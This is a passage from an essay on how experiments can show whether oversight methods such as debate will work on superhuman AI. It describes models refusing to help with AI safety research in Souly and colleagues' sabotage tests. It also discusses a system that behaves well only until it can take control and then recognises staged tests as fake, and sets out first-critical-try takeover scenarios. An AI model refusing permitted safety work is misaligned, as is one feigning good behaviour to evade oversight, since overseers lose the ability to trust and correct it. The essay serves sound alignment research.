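| Type of experiment | Overseer | System | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only | A small model | A model told what to argue | Test questions |
| Human overseer | Recruited people | A model told what to argue | Test questions |
| Realistic work | People who do the job | A model trained to win approval | Copies of real tasks |
| Trial in use | People who do the job | A released system | Their own daily work |

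On the top rung, a company would randomly assign oversight methods to its own projects and count the errors discovered later. Employees could agree in advance to such trials without knowing when one was running.

The debates that Khan and colleagues ran in 2024 belong on the second rung. The next table uses Harrison and List's features to compare them with the target case.

| Feature | Khan and colleagues' human debates | People overseeing a superhuman system |
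|---|---|---|
| Participants | Screened judges and 2024-era debaters | Reviewers of mixed ability and a system better than any expert |
| Information | Only the debaters had read the story | Reviewers may have every document and still not understand the work |
| What they judge | Answers to questions about science fiction | Software, research and plans |
| Rules | Debaters had a word limit, and a tool marked genuine quotations | There may be no tool that can confirm the key evidence |
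| Stakes | Debaters weren't trained to win, though the most persuasive draft was used | Long training may have rewarded winning |
| Environment | 47 questions over four weeks | Daily work for years |

The difference in subject matter probably affects how much debate helps more than whether it helps. The quotation tool is a bigger concern because it gave judges a few facts they could trust completely. Carro and colleagues later ran debates with no hidden text to quote, and people still seemed to benefit. That is reassuring, although the topics and debaters had changed too.

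The difference in ability between the weaker system and the superhuman one is the hardest to address, because testing in a more natural setting doesn't change it. Researchers would have to repeat the series of increasingly natural experiments with each generation of models, and even the results from the most natural setting would describe only the generation tested.

### Vary the suspected difference

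If a critic suspects that a difference between the experiment and the target matters, researchers can vary it inside the experiment. Kagel and Levin varied the number of bidders, and Katok and Kwasnica varied the speed of the auction clock.

To test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, Souly and colleagues built scenarios from four factors: the purpose of the research, the kind of work involved, whether the model was helping to change itself or a different model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. By changing some factors and keeping the others fixed, they could see what made models refuse to help. The purpose of the research generally mattered most.

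Souly and colleagues also found that their test setup had accidentally provoked some refusals. The model that ran the simulations had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them more troubling. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to teach it to solve pupils' homework for them, and the models under test sometimes refused to help. Without a comparison on ordinary research tasks, the researchers might have attributed these refusals to the models under test. They removed the instructions from some versions of the test.

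Varying one feature at a time can miss harmful combinations. Suppose debate normally adds 10 points to a judge's accuracy, but only 7 if the material is harder and 8 if the debaters have trained to win. If the two losses add up, debate will add 5 points when both changes occur. But trained debaters might use the difficulty of the material to hide their mistakes, so that debate lowers accuracy by 6 points. With two settings for each of the six features, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Testing the original design, each single change and each pair takes 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 experiments. These would catch this problem but not one that needs three changes at once.

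Researchers can vary only the differences they have thought of, within the range they can reach. They may find a trend by making the debaters as capable as current technology allows, but they can't tell from this where it ends.

### Record a forecast and score it on the next generation

Researchers can treat the next generation of models as a smaller-scale stand-in for the superhuman system. They use only current models to predict how an oversight method will perform on the next generation, and publish the prediction before anyone runs the test. This prevents them from dismissing an unwelcome result by claiming afterwards that their prediction was never meant to cover that setting.

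A useful forecast gives a direction, a range for the size of the effect, and a reason. The invented method described earlier added 12 points at a capability gap of 1 and 8 points at a gap of 2. Someone who thinks the effect is constant would predict about 10 points at a gap of 3, while someone who expects the decline to continue would predict 4. A result of 4 would count against the first theory, even though both correctly predicted that the method would help. Researchers should also compare their forecasts with the simple guess that nothing will change, since a complicated theory that can't beat this guess adds little.

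Parts of this test already exist. Williams and colleagues predicted how OpenAI's new models would behave after release and scored the predictions, but they made them by running the new models on old conversations. A forecast of how well oversight will work would have to come from weaker models. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tried methods from small models on larger ones. If they had recorded forecasts first, the results would have shown whether they could tell in advance which methods would still work. Engels and colleagues' scaling curves are also specific enough to test on models beyond the range used to fit them.

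A good record takes a long time to build. Someone who guesses directions by tossing a coin has only a 3% chance of being right five times in a row. But a forecaster who is wrong one time in five will still manage it about a third of the time, because

0.8⁵ = 0.33

Researchers would need 29 correct forecasts in a row to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. They can't wait for 29 generations of models, so they would have to make forecasts about many methods and tasks within each generation. Those forecasts aren't fully independent, since one unexpected change in how developers train models could make them all fail.

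Researchers should also try forecasting two or three generations ahead. A theory that predicts only the next small improvement might do badly if the step to a superhuman system is larger than the steps before it.

### Hide the check where answers can be checked

In some domains, AI systems can already solve problems that had defeated human experts, and software can check the answers. Formally verified mathematics is the clearest case. Researchers can use proof-checking software to determine whether a proof is correct and hide the result from the overseer. Unlike most weak analogues, an experiment on theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove would pair a human overseer with a system that has outperformed human experts.

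Such an experiment might use 200 newly proved theorems of this kind. The software has confirmed the proofs, but the mathematicians taking part haven't seen them. For half of the theorems, the system explains in ordinary language why the theorem is true, and for the rest it argues for the opposite claim, which the experimenter knows is false. The mathematicians then judge all 200 explanations, some with the help of an opposing system and some without. Suppose the results are as follows.

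| Method | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Explanation with an opponent | 85 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 77.5% |

The opponent halves the number of false claims the mathematicians accept, but it also leads them to accept five fewer true ones. Researchers could repeat the experiment as systems improve and see whether the benefit shrinks. They would also have to check that each formal statement means the same as the sentence the mathematicians read, because the software checks only the formal version.

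Existing experiments have some of these features. Debate researchers routinely hide an answer key from the judge, but mostly on questions that experts can answer. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles in their weak-to-strong experiments, though their student models were not superhuman players. Chess would also suit the hidden-check design, because chess programs have been better than the best people for decades and can score any chess advice.

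Experiments on mathematics may mislead researchers about how a model will behave on work that nobody can check, partly because the training differs. When software scores a model's proofs, training rewards the model for being right, but when people score its business plans, training rewards it for seeming right. A model might therefore explain mathematics honestly and still have learned to mislead people about business. To imitate the second kind of training, researchers could train a model on mathematics using only overseers' approval, and use the software's scores only to measure the result.

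The tasks also differ, so debate could work well on proofs because they break into small steps, and then fail on plans that don't. A false proof has at least one step that doesn't follow, which an opponent can point to and a judge can examine, but a bad plan may contain no single mistake, and its faults may depend on how people react to it years later.

Weak-to-strong results vary by type of task. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student models did much worse at predicting what people prefer than on language questions. Experimenters can partly address this by including questions whose answers arrive later, such as the result of an unfinished clinical trial. The overseer has to judge the system's prediction before anyone can check it, and the experimenter scores that judgement when the trial ends.

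### The untested last step

In all these tests, people can still notice and correct a system that fails, which may not be true of a superhuman system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the step to the first AI system that could defeat people if it turned against them is different from all earlier steps, because nobody would get a second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

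The extrapolator's circle is most severe here, because the only direct way to learn how a system behaves when it could cause irreversible harm is to put it in that position. Gaining the ability to succeed at causing such harm could also plausibly reverse a system's behaviour. If it had behaved well only to protect a later opportunity, it would no longer have that reason. Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but a capable system may recognise that it is fake, and a weak system that is fooled may not resemble its successors.

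Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) separates this worry into several cases. A single system might be able to take control by itself, or many systems might be able to do so only by acting together. Developers face a first critical try only if they let one of these situations arise. They could delay it by limiting what systems can do, or by making sure that no group of systems could take control. The last step is therefore partly a matter of choice, though holding back may be difficult if rival companies or countries don't do the same.

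The usual reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can approach the target gradually. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, continuity gives some reason to expect similar results from one system to the next. Howick and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors could introduce a treatment slowly and modify it according to what they observe. They also report an example of why the size of the step matters. A treatment that worked in a trial excluding everyone over 60 will probably work for someone aged 61, but it may not for someone aged 90.

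The drug benoxaprofen was effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it routinely. Doctors had reason to expect trouble, because the liver breaks down the drug and often works less well in frail old people. Introducing it to progressively older patients might have revealed the danger with fewer deaths, because the harm was visible and doctors could stop prescribing the drug.

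The gradual approach to superhuman AI relies on similar assumptions. The effect of oversight must not change too quickly as capability grows, and each increase in capability must be small, which developers may not know until they have trained the next system. They also need enough time to test each system before moving to the next. Failures must appear while developers can still fix them, which is doubtful if the system is hiding its aims.

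An example shows how much depends on the final step. Suppose there are 20 steps, and at each one the developer has a 98% chance of being right that oversight still works. If nobody ever notices a mistake, the chance of being right every time is

0.98²⁰ = 67%

Now suppose developers catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes on the first 19 steps, but can't repair one on the last. The chance of success rises to

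0.998¹⁹ × 0.98 = 94%

This assumes that the last inference is as reliable as the others, which may be false if being able to win changes how systems behave. If the last step has an 80% chance of being right, the overall chance of success falls to 77%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the only step developers couldn't rehearse.
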